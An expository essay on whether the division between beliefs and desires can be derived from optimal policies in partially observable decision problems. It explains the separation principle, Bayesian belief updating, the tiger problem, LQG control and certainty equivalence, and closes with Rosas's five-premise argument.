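# Can beliefs and desires be derived from optimal policies?

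## Belief-desire explanation and decisions about a hidden world

In psychology, economics and ordinary conversation, people explain an agent's actions by its beliefs about how things are and its desires about how it would like them to be. The agent takes the action that, given its beliefs, seems likely to satisfy its desires. Economists represent beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities. In either form, the explanation depends on a prior assumption that the agent has these two separate kinds of state.

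The division between beliefs and desires could be a habit of human explanation, useful for keeping track of other people but no special guide to how minds or machines work. Or it could follow from what acting well requires, so that anything that chose well in a world it could not fully see would have a belief-like part and a desire-like part. The mathematical version of this second possibility uses the separation principle, a result in control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards). Under this principle, a designer can always build a best possible rule for acting in a partly hidden world from one part that estimates the state of the world and another that chooses actions. The separation argument is the claim that this result derives the belief-desire division instead of assuming it.

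### How belief-desire explanation works

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who is walking down the street when she stops, turns and runs back the way she came. They use this case to show how much people read into a few seconds of movement. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Suppose a bystander guesses that she wants to catch a train and has realised that her ticket is at home. This guess needs both the desire and the belief to explain why she runs back. If she thought the ticket was in her pocket, wanting the train would keep her walking towards the station, and if she knew the ticket was at home but was only out for a stroll, she would have no reason to run.

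*Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) states the rule behind belief-desire explanation as a law: if someone desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring *p* about, and is able to bring *q* about, then that person brings *q* about, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies. The rule predicts an action from a belief and a desire. It can also be used to infer a belief and a desire from an action, but this is much harder because many belief-desire pairs fit the same action.

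Baker and his co-authors tested this backwards inference, from actions to goals, in three experiments. People watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged their goals, and a model that inverted roughly rational planning predicted those judgements well. Baker and colleagues also recount that infants of six to twelve months expect even two-dimensional shapes on a screen to take efficient routes to a goal. These findings are evidence about the people doing the explaining. People readily apply belief-desire explanation to shapes that have no minds, so the fact that it comes naturally is weak evidence that it is true of whatever they apply it to.

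Economics relies on the same backward inference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example: someone gets out of bed because a sense of duty was stronger than the desire to stay there, and claiming that the desire to stay was stronger would make no sense without further explanation. John von Neumann turned this kind of inference into a measuring procedure. It assigns utility 0 to one reward and utility 1 to a better one. If an agent is indifferent between some third reward and a lottery that gives the better one with probability 1/5 and the worse one otherwise, the third reward has utility 1/5. The procedure measures desires only if the agent already weighs utilities by probabilities, and it does not explain why an agent should do so.

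### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually tell beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world is wrong and should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world need not be wrong, and gives the agent some reason to change the world. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, connect the idea with David Hume, who denied that desires represent anything. They also retell Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops with a list while a detective tries to write down what he buys. The two lists might be identical, but if "butter" is written down and there is none in the basket, the shopper corrects the mismatch by fetching some and the detective by crossing out the word.

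The direction-of-fit metaphor has been hard to make precise. *A State of Besire* (2021) attributes to Michael Smith a causal proposal, on which a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist. This proposal has trouble with stubborn people, who keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, and with desires that fade once their object is plainly out of reach. Other philosophers prefer a normative reading, on which reasoning about what is the case and reasoning about what to do are subject to different standards. Sobel and Copp reject direction-of-fit accounts altogether.

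The metaphor still provides a test. A mathematical result that yields beliefs and desires should yield one component that new evidence corrects and another that new evidence alone does not change.

Desire is also closely tied to action, and the most widely held theory of desire is based on that connection. Anscombe called trying to get a thing the "primitive sign" of wanting it. But someone can want a thing without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Janet may crave a yellow mango when she has none and is not willing to go shopping. An action-based theory therefore identifies her desire with a disposition to act, which may not lead to action in some circumstances.

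### Whether folk psychology is true, useful or false

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and similar states. Philosophers disagree about what the practice commits its users to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) contrasts "heavy-duty" readings, which take talk of beliefs at face value, with "light-duty" ones.

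Jerry Fodor is the standard example of a heavy-duty realist. Such a realist holds that the woman in the street has an inner state with the content that her ticket is at home, and that this state is one of the causes of her running. If she had no such state, the explanation would be false, however well it predicted where she went.

Daniel Dennett asks for much less. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. People who take this stance treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Anything whose behaviour they can predict well this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). On this view, beliefs are about as real as centres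 of gravity. They capture a pattern in behaviour, and nobody expects to find one by opening the system up. Later authors have given the stance a mathematical form.

Churchland thinks that folk psychology is probably false. He treats it as an empirical theory and judges it as one. In his view, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or the ability to catch a fly ball on the run, and it has barely improved since Sophocles. It also connects with none of the sciences that increasingly explain the human body and brain, which reminds him of alchemy when chemistry was taking shape. He concludes that outright elimination of folk psychology is a serious possibility, though he doesn't claim to have proved it false.

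Churchland considers a defence of folk psychology that resembles the separation argument. It holds that folk psychology describes how an ideally rational agent would manage its beliefs and desires, so human lapses do not count against it. Churchland first replies that using logical relations between propositions does not make a law normative, just as using arithmetical relations between numbers does not make the gas law normative. He adds that the rationality folk psychology describes is rather stunted and far from ideal. His most important reply for the present question is that a deeper account of good thinking might not use beliefs and desires, even if people's current account does.

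A derivation could bear on that last reply. If we could derive the division between belief and desire from premises about optimal action that mention neither, we would have some reason to expect the division in a deeper account too. His complaints about sleep and fly balls would be unaffected, since they concern what actual brains do. And "belief" in the derived sense might mean much less than what Fodor or the woman's bystander has in mind.

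### A decision problem with a hidden state

The formal side of the argument needs a model of acting with incomplete information. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce theirs with the example of a robot finding its way round an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and corridors sometimes look like corners. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but not know which. The robot's location is a hidden state, a condition of the world that affects the outcome but that the agent does not observe directly. The robot receives observations, which are signals that depend on the hidden state and can mislead. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, so the robot needs some memory of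 what it has done and seen.

The same paper contains a much smaller problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening has a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Opening the prize door has a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door has a reward of −100. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an earlier conference paper by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, had already used the puzzle and describes it as a modified version of a classic problem.

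In the original game, after the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random behind one of two closed doors and play continues. In a simplified version, which is easier to work with, opening a door ends the episode and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The simplification changes the agent's behaviour. With two steps left in the original game, the optimal first move is to listen, however sure the agent already is, because opening a door would reset the tiger and leave the agent to take the last step without knowing where the tiger is. Without the reset, an agent that is sure enough can open a door immediately.

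Problems of this type are partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. "Markov" means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP as a tuple of six items:

(*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *Ω*, *O*)

The full definition of the agent's task also includes the starting probabilities *b*₀ and a discount factor *γ*, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

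| Symbol | Meaning | In the simplified tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The set of possible states of the world | Tiger left, tiger right, and "finished" |
| *A* | The set of actions | Listen, open left, open right |
| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door leads to "finished" |
| *R*(*s*, *a*) | The expected immediate reward for action *a* in state *s* | −1 for listening, +10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger, 0 once finished |
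| *Ω* | The set of observations | Tiger heard on the left, tiger heard on the right, and a blank signal once finished |
| *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) | The probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′ | After listening, 0.85 for the tiger's true side and 0.15 for the other |
| *b*₀ | The probability of each state at the start | ½ for tiger left, ½ for tiger right |
| *γ* | The discount factor | 1, meaning no discounting |

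The agent never sees *s*. By time *t* it has only its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations:

*h*ₜ = (*a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

A policy *π* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. The reward is the number that scores each step, and the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect:

*V*(*π*) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

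Here E is the average over where the tiger starts, what the agent hears, and any randomness in the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Three policies for the tiger problem show how much it helps to use the history of reports. Opening a door at once wins the prize half the time, for a value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Listening once and then opening the door where the tiger was not reported gives −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −7.5. No rule that uses only the latest report can do better, however long it waits. A third policy is to listen until two reports agree, which takes at most three reports, and then open the other door. The agent then wins the prize with probability about 0.94 and listens 2.255 times on average, for a value of about +1.06. This policy is not optimal, but it is the only one of the three with a positive value.

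### What a derivation would have to deliver

A policy written out in full is a list that pairs each history with an action. For example, an entry might pair "left, right, left" with "listen". After *n* rounds of listening there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of reports, so a list covering up to ten rounds has 2,047 entries. None of them is labelled as a belief about the tiger or a desire for the prize. The tuple does include hidden states, but *T* and *O* describe the doors, the tiger and the reliability of the reports, not the inside of the agent.

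To derive the belief-desire division, then, is to start from this problem, which asks only for the map from histories to actions that earns the most reward, and to find the division in its solution. In symbols, the derivation should show that some optimal policy has the form

*π*\*(*h*) = *g*(*f*(*h*))

where *f* turns the history into something and *g* turns that something into an action. This form alone is worth nothing. Let *f* pass the history along unchanged and let *g* do all the work, and every policy has it. The result becomes interesting only if the output of *f* is an estimate of the hidden state, if *f* depends on how the world works and not on the reward, and if the reward enters through *g* alone. The reward itself is part of the problem from the start, so a derivation of this kind could explain why desires stand apart from beliefs but could not explain why an agent has any desires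 in the first place.

These conditions are easy to check in the tiger problem. If the prize rises from 10 to 1,000, the agent should change how long it listens before it opens a door, but its estimate of the tiger's location after any given sequence of reports should stay the same.

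## How an optimal policy splits into estimation and choice

An agent that has heard the tiger twice on the left and once on the right can calculate the probability that the tiger is on the left without knowing the reward for opening either door. By the separation principle, an agent in a POMDP loses no expected reward if it first calculates such probabilities and then chooses its action using only them. The proof needs only Bayes' rule and backward induction from the last decision.

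### The belief state and its update

The belief state *b*ₜ is the Bayesian posterior over hidden states given the history. For each state *s*,

*b*ₜ(*s*) = Pr(*s*ₜ = *s* | *h*ₜ)

A simpler summary would be the single most probable state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this isn't enough in general, because a lost agent may do best to read a map or look for a landmark, and the most probable location alone doesn't show how uncertain the agent is about where it is.

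The agent doesn't have to go back over its whole history each time it observes something. It can compute the new belief state *b*′ from the old one *b*, its latest action *a* and its latest observation *o*. First it predicts where the action will have taken the world:

*b̄*(*s*′) = Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)

Then it corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, weighting each state by how probable that state made the observation:

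*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) *b̄*(*s*′) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) = Σₛ′ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) *b̄*(*s*′), and it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. *U*(*b*, *a*, *o*) denotes the whole calculation, which engineers sometimes call the Bayes filter.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three, which look identical. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If the robot then sees no goal, the correction step rules out the third square and rescales the probabilities to 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move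 east again and still sees no goal, they become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now probably at the eastern end, although its observations alone can't distinguish that square from the first two.

The belief update starts from *b*₀ and uses *T* and *O*, but not the reward or the policy. It doesn't need the policy because the agent chooses each action using only the history it already has and possibly some randomness, so the choice gives it no new evidence about the hidden state. Two agents with opposite rewards therefore have the same belief state if they have the same history and the same knowledge of *T*, *O* and *b*₀.

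### Why the belief state is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to a stated purpose. The whole history is trivially sufficient for any purpose. The belief state is by definition sufficient for estimating the present hidden state, but showing that it is also sufficient for earning reward requires an argument.

The argument starts with the next reward. If the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, its expected immediate reward is an average over the states it might be in:

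*ρ*(*b*, *a*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*)

The history affects this average, and what the agent will believe next, only through *b*. The probability of each observation, Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), depends only on *b* and *a*, and each observation leads to the belief state *U*(*b*, *a*, *o*). So two histories that produce the same belief state give the agent the same expected reward from every action and the same odds of reaching any later belief state. In the tiger problem, "left, right, left" and a single "left" are two such histories.

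Now suppose the agent has *n* decisions to make, at times 0 to *n* − 1. Let *J*ₜ(*h*) be the most reward it can expect from time *t* onwards after history *h*. At the last decision there is no future to consider:

*J*ₙ₋₁(*h*) = maxₐ *ρ*(*b*, *a*)

This depends on *h* only through *b*, so we can write it as *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*). At any earlier decision, the agent has to add what it can expect afterwards:

*J*ₜ(*h*) = maxₐ [ *ρ*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* Σₒ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *J*ₜ₊₁(*h*, *a*, *o*) ]

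If *J*ₜ₊₁ depends only on the belief state at time *t* + 1, we can replace it with *V*ₜ₊₁(*U*(*b*, *a*, *o*)). Then everything inside the square brackets depends on the history only through *b*, and so do the maximum and the set of actions that achieve it. The property holds at the last decision, and it holds at each earlier decision if it holds at the next one, so it holds at every decision.

To get a policy, pick one of the best actions for each belief state and call it *g*ₜ(*b*). Let *f*(*h*) be the belief state that repeated updating produces from *h*. Then

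*π*\*ₜ(*h*) = *g*ₜ(*f*(*h*))

is optimal among all policies, including those that remember every detail of the history and those that randomise. (A random choice earns an average of what the actions earn, which can't exceed the best of them.) This is the separation principle. The function *f* is the inference module, which turns the history into a belief state, and *g* is the control module, which turns the belief state into an action.

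The theorem guarantees that some optimal policy has this form, without ruling out others. When two actions tie, an agent could break the tie by some irrelevant feature of its history and still be optimal. With a finite number of decisions, the control module may also need to know how many are left. If the agent goes on for ever and *γ* is below 1, distant rewards fade and a single function *g* will do for every step. Its values satisfy

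*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *ρ*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* Σₒ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*U*(*b*, *a*, *o*)) ]

### The belief MDP

The proof replaces a problem with hidden states by one with none. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a POMDP in which the agent sees the state. In the belief MDP, the "state" is the belief state, which the agent can always compute. The actions are the original ones, the reward is *ρ*(*b*, *a*), and the chance of moving from *b* to *b*′ is the total probability of the observations that would lead there:

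*τ*(*b*, *a*, *b*′) = Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), summed over every *o* with *U*(*b*, *a*, *o*) = *b*′

A policy that is optimal for the belief MDP, fed by the correct update, is optimal for the original POMDP.

The reward *ρ* is what the agent will really receive on average, because the update computes the belief state from a correct model, so the probabilities in *b* match how often the agent really is in each state. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward looks strange, since the agent seems to be rewarded just for believing that it is in a good state. The agent can't increase its reward by wishful thinking, however, because it doesn't choose its belief state. If the update were faulty, the agent would be maximising something other than its real average reward.

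Both modules use the world model, meaning knowledge of *T* and *O*, but only the control module uses the reward. The inference module uses the world model to interpret observations. The control module needs it because *τ* is built from *T* and *O*, and because the best action depends on where each action might lead and what the agent might learn.

A drawback of the conversion is that even two hidden states produce infinitely many belief states, one for every probability between 0 and 1. The lecture chapter *Problems with Partial Information* gives the backward induction for continuous states but warns that the posterior might be no more compact than the history and could even be harder to store.

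*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) shows that when a finite number of decisions remain, the best achievable value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief state *b*, which makes the problem manageable. The function has this shape because its value at each *b* is the highest of a set of linear functions, one for each complete plan of what to do after every possible observation. A plan has a fixed value in each hidden state, so its value at *b* is the average of those values weighted by *b*, which is linear in *b*.

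With one decision left in the tiger problem, there are three plans. If *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth 110*p* − 100, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110*p*, and listening is worth −1. The value of the best plan is the highest of these three lines, which is flat between 0.1 and 0.9 and rises as *p* approaches 0 or 1. This convex shape also implies that free information never hurts on average. The belief states that an observation might produce average to the prediction *b̄*, and the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at their average.

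Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the control of random processes with incomplete information back to Albert Shiryaev and Eugene Dynkin. He credits Alvin Drake with the first explicit POMDP model and Charlotte Striebel with proving that the posterior suffices for a wide class of control problems. At about the same time, Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Masanao Aoki both formulated the problem with a finite number of decisions. Rhenius (1974), in *Incomplete Information in Markovian Decision Models*, and Yuškevič (1976), in *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information*, extended the conversion to much more general state spaces. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, developed an algorithm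 for the infinite-horizon discounted problem. Two decades later, Kaelbling and colleagues connected this work with AI planning.

The theorem needs several conditions. The process must have the Markov property, for observations as well as states. Rewards must add up over time, as they do in *V*(*π*). The agent must know *T*, *O*, *R* and *b*₀, and Monahan uses this condition to distinguish POMDPs from problems in which the decision maker also has to learn the rules of the process. The agent must be able to compute the belief state and remember enough to keep it up to date. The actions open to the agent can't depend on the hidden state, because then the agent wouldn't know which actions it could take. If the agent sees its rewards as they arrive, *Ω* must include them as observations, because a reward can be a clue to the state.

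### The tiger problem solved

In the simplified tiger problem, the belief state before the agent opens a door is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at ½. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the first report is "left", the correction step gives

0.85 × ½ / (0.85 × ½ + 0.15 × ½) = 0.85

A second "left" raises this to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.970, and a third to 0.614125 / 0.6175 = 0.995. A "right" report cancels a "left" one exactly, so the order of the reports doesn't matter. All the agent needs is the lead, the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other. If the lead is *k*, the probability that the tiger is on the leading side is

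*p*ₖ = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

The 2,047 possible sequences of up to ten reports reduce to just 21 leads, from ten for the right to ten for the left.

A policy that listens until one side leads by *k* reports and then opens the other door gets 10*p*ₖ − 100(1 − *p*ₖ) = 110*p*ₖ − 100 on average from the final door. Each report subtracts 1, so we also need the average number of reports. Each report moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is *k* in favour of the true side with probability *p*ₖ and *k* against it otherwise, which averages *k*(2*p*ₖ − 1). The average number of reports is therefore *k*(2*p*ₖ − 1) / 0.7. With a lead of three, that is 3 × 0.98907 / 0.7 = 4.24 reports, and the policy is worth 9.40 − 4.24 = 5.16.

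If the tiger costs only 20, the final door is worth 30*p*ₖ − 20 instead, and nothing else in the calculation changes.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Probability that it is right | Average number of reports | Door's value, tiger at −100 | Policy's value, tiger at −100 | Door's value, tiger at −20 | Policy's value, tiger at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.00 | −6.50 | −7.50 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
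| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 6.68 | 3.99 | 9.09 | **6.41** |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 9.40 | **5.16** | 9.84 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 9.89 | 4.19 | 9.97 | 4.27 |

The best of these policies waits for a lead of three when finding the tiger is worth −100, and for a lead of two when it is worth −20.

No other policy can do better. Each listen subtracts 1 from the reward and the prize is 10, so an agent that listens again can never expect more than 9. With the tiger at −100, opening at a lead of three is worth 9.40, so the agent should open. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68. If the agent listens instead, the next report agrees with the lead with probability 0.829, which raises the lead to three, worth 9.40. Otherwise the lead falls to one, where carrying on with the same policy is worth 6.16. Listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 6.16 = 7.84, which beats opening. At a lead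 of one, opening is worth −6.50 and carrying on 6.16; at zero, opening is worth −45 and carrying on 5.16. With the tiger at −20, opening at a lead of two is worth 9.09, which is above the limit of 9 for listening again, while at a lead of one carrying on is worth 7.41 and opening only 5.50.

After two reports of "left", an agent thus has the same belief state, 0.970, whether the penalty for opening the tiger's door is large or small. With the large penalty it keeps listening, and with the small one it opens the right-hand door. The change in reward has changed the control module but not the inference module. With the penalty back at −100 and the prize raised from 10 to 1,000, the same method gives a required lead of four reports.

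The control module also changes with the world model. Suppose the agent's hearing fails, so that each new report is right only half the time. If its belief state is already 0.970 and the reward for meeting the tiger is −100, it should open the door for an expected reward of 6.68, because listening again would reduce its reward by 1 and provide no information. With the same belief state and rewards but good hearing, it should listen again.

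In the original game, where opening a door starts a new round, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy opens a door at a lead of two, even though the penalty for finding the tiger is 100. Extra listening in this version delays the next prize. If we ignore discounting, waiting for a lead of two earns an average of 3.99 per round, which takes 2.68 reports and one door opening on average, or about 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three earns only 0.98 per step. When they reduced the accuracy of each report from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five.

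### Linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise

In one important class of problems, we can solve for both modules exactly with a few lines of algebra. Engineers call it the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, or LQG. Picture a ship that drifts sideways off its course. Its distance from the course is *x*ₜ, the helmsman's correction is *u*ₜ, and an imperfect instrument gives a reading *y*ₜ:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *αx*ₜ + *βu*ₜ + *v*ₜ

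*y*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *w*ₜ

The random drift *v*ₜ and the instrument error *w*ₜ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances *D* and *M*, and the starting position is also Gaussian. The agent wants to keep the ship near its course without steering too hard, so it minimises the expected cost

E[ *qx*ₙ² + Σₜ (*qx*ₜ² + *ru*ₜ²) ]

with *q* ≥ 0 and *r* > 0, where the sum runs over times 0 to *n* − 1. A cost is just a reward with the sign reversed. With several dimensions, the numbers *α*, *β*, *q* and *r* become matrices and the derivation goes through in the same way.

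Linear equations turn Gaussian variables into Gaussian variables, so the belief state is always Gaussian and two numbers describe it completely, its mean *m*ₜ and its variance *P*ₜ. The update then reduces to the Kalman filter. The prediction step is

*m̄* = *αm*ₜ + *βu*ₜ and *P̄* = *α*²*P*ₜ + *D*

and the correction step moves the mean part of the way towards the new reading:

*κ* = *P̄* / (*P̄* + *M*)

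*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m̄* + *κ*(*y*ₜ₊₁ − *m̄*) and *P*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *κ*)*P̄*

If the instrument is poor, *M* is large and *κ* is small, so the agent mostly keeps its prediction. The variance equations contain no readings or actions, so the agent could calculate in advance how uncertain it will be at every future step.

For the control module, we work backwards again. Suppose that from time *t* + 1 onwards the lowest expected cost has the form *K* E[*x*²ₜ₊₁] + *c*, where *K* and *c* don't depend on the agent's actions and the average is over its belief state at that time. This is true at the end, with *K* = *q* and *c* = 0. At time *t*, dropping the subscripts, the agent has to minimise

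(*q* + *Kα*²) E[*x*²] + *KD* + *c* + 2*Kαβmu* + (*r* + *Kβ*²)*u*²

Only the last two terms contain *u*, and their minimum is at

*u* = −*Lm*, with *L* = *Kαβ* / (*r* + *Kβ*²)

The number *L* is the feedback gain. Substituting this *u* lowers the cost by *LKαβm*². Since *m*² = E[*x*²] − *P*, the cost from time *t* has the assumed form again, with new values

*K*ₜ = *q* + *Kα*² − *LKαβ*

*c*ₜ = *c* + *KD* + *LKαβP*

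The second line contains the agent's uncertainty *P*. Uncertainty makes the agent do worse, but no action can change *P*, so the loss is the same whatever the agent does and doesn't affect which action is best.

For example, when *α*, *β*, *q*, *r*, *D* and *M* are all 1, *K* settles at 1.618 and *L* at 0.618 far from the final step. If the helmsman's best estimate is that the ship is 10 metres to the right of its course, the optimal correction is 6.18 metres to the left, whether that estimate is accurate to within a few centimetres or is little better than a guess.

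### When a point estimate is enough

The feedback gain *L* contains neither *D* nor *M*. It is the gain the agent would use if it could see the ship's position perfectly and there were no random drift. To act optimally under uncertainty, the agent applies the same gain to its estimate *m* instead of the true position. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence.

The literature often reserves "separation" for policies that use only the mean of the posterior. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) follow this convention in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* and treat certainty equivalence as a special case of separation. The separation principle for POMDPs is broader because the control module can use the whole posterior.

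The tiger problem shows why the agent has to use its whole posterior when it chooses. An agent that treated its most probable state as certain would open a door after the first report, for a value of −7.50 instead of the optimal 5.16. The posterior mean doesn't help either, because no state lies between a tiger on the left and a tiger on the right. The penalties are also lopsided, since opening the wrong door yields 110 less than opening the right one, and the agent can make that error less likely by listening. In the ship's case, an error of a given size has the same penalty in either direction, and uncertainty about position adds a fixed amount to the expected quadratic penalty.

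### Actions that change what the agent will learn

Certainty equivalence in the ship example depends on steering having no effect on *P*. In general, an action may change both the state of the world and how much the agent will later know about that state. Alexander Feldbaum, who studied such problems in the early 1960s, called this the dual effect of control.

Listening for the tiger has only the second effect. Many actions have both, sometimes by accident. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that drives forward, crashes, and so discovers that it is in a dead end. Nothing has to be added to the belief MDP to handle such actions, because *τ* already covers both effects. But the dual effect makes the best action much harder to find. *Problems with Partial Information* explains that an optimal controller always consists of an estimator and an actuator, but the two can't be designed independently,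 because actions that keep the immediate cost low may make the state harder to estimate later.

The dual effect disappears in the linear case because the agent knows its own actions. The ship's position is the sum of its unsteered position, where it would have been if nobody had touched the wheel, and the total effect of the steering so far. The agent can calculate the effect of the steering exactly and subtract it from each reading. This leaves a noisy reading of the unsteered position, which doesn't depend on the steering. The agent therefore has the same evidence about the only thing it is unsure of, however it steers.

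This trick fails as soon as the agent doesn't know how strongly its actions work. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a small problem of this kind:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.7*x*ₜ + *θu*ₜ + 3.5 + *v*ₜ

The agent starts at *x* = 0, sees *x* perfectly and takes two actions. It minimizes half the sum of the squared states it reaches and 0.2 times its squared actions. It doesn't know *θ*, which has mean 0 and variance 0.5 at the start, and the noise has variance 0.2. We can treat an unknown constant like *θ* as part of the hidden state, so the problem still has a belief state and the separation principle still applies. But *θ* multiplies the action, so the equations are no longer linear in the unknowns.

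A certainty-equivalent agent replaces *θ* with its mean, 0, concludes that its actions have no effect, and so does nothing. The state drifts to about 3.5 and then to about 5.95, and the agent learns nothing about *θ*. Its average cost was 24.10. The best first action was 1.67, which reduced the average cost to 17.60. By Bayes' rule, an action of that size cuts the variance of *θ* from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the agent knows which way to push next and roughly how hard. Bar-Shalom and Tse call acting to reduce uncertainty in this way "probing".

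In most of their other examples, uncertainty made the best action smaller instead. When *θ* had mean −0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the certainty-equivalent first action was 5.30, with an average cost of 17.18, and the best was 2.46, with an average cost of 12.50. When *θ* is poorly known, a large action makes the next state hard to predict, so the optimal agent takes a smaller one, which they call caution. The certainty-equivalent agent missed both effects because they depend on the variance of *θ*, and it used only the mean.

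Two years earlier, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) had connected the two ideas in a theorem in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. It covers problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of observation, and the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. They argued that for these problems, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if actions don't affect the posterior variance. The "if" part follows from the same algebra as in the ship example, where *c* doesn't affect the minimisation as long as *P* doesn't depend on the actions.

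The "only if" part is false. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof and built a counterexample in which the dual effect is present but certainty equivalence is still optimal. A hidden quantity starts with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The agent acts once, learns only whether the quantity is now positive or negative, and acts again. The first action affects how much the agent learns, because the sign is most informative when positive and negative are equally likely, and a push in either direction makes one of them more likely. But the initial estimate is zero, so the certainty-equivalent first action is also zero, which keeps the sign as informative as possible. Derpich and Yüksel also replaced the condition for the "if" part with a weaker one, which has to hold only for a suitable set of policies that includes the optimal one, rather than for every possible sequence of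 actions.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, examine the question one decision at a time. In their model each reading is *y* = *θu* + *e*, where *e* is noise with variance 1, and an action *u* reduces the variance of *θ* from *P* to *P* / (1 + *Pu*²), so the agent learns from every non-zero action. They prove that the certainty-equivalent action can still be the best choice at a given step, provided that it minimises the immediate cost and the expected later cost doesn't depend on the action. For a whole sequence of decisions, this would have to hold at every step, which they don't try to establish.

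## The argument that the split yields beliefs and desires

Fernando Rosas, a researcher at XOR Labs and the University of Sussex, argues that the separation principle explains where the division between beliefs and desires comes from. He makes the case in *The separation principle: where do beliefs and desires come from?*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong.

*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, another post on the forum, says it seems obvious that rational preferences decompose into beliefs and values, but much less obvious why they should. It says the question matters because people think of beliefs as more objective than values and more capable of being right or wrong.

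### The premises

Rosas's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The problem is to find a policy that earns as much expected reward as possible. Its statement mentions behaviour and reward, but no beliefs or other internal states of the agent.
2. Some optimal policy consists of two modules, and the output of one is the input of the other.
3. What the first module passes to the second is the belief state.
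4. Reward directs only the second module.
5. A module that estimates how the world is plays the role of belief, and a module that reward directs plays the role of desire.
6. Beliefs and desires are therefore properties of optimal solutions, and nobody has to assume them at the start.

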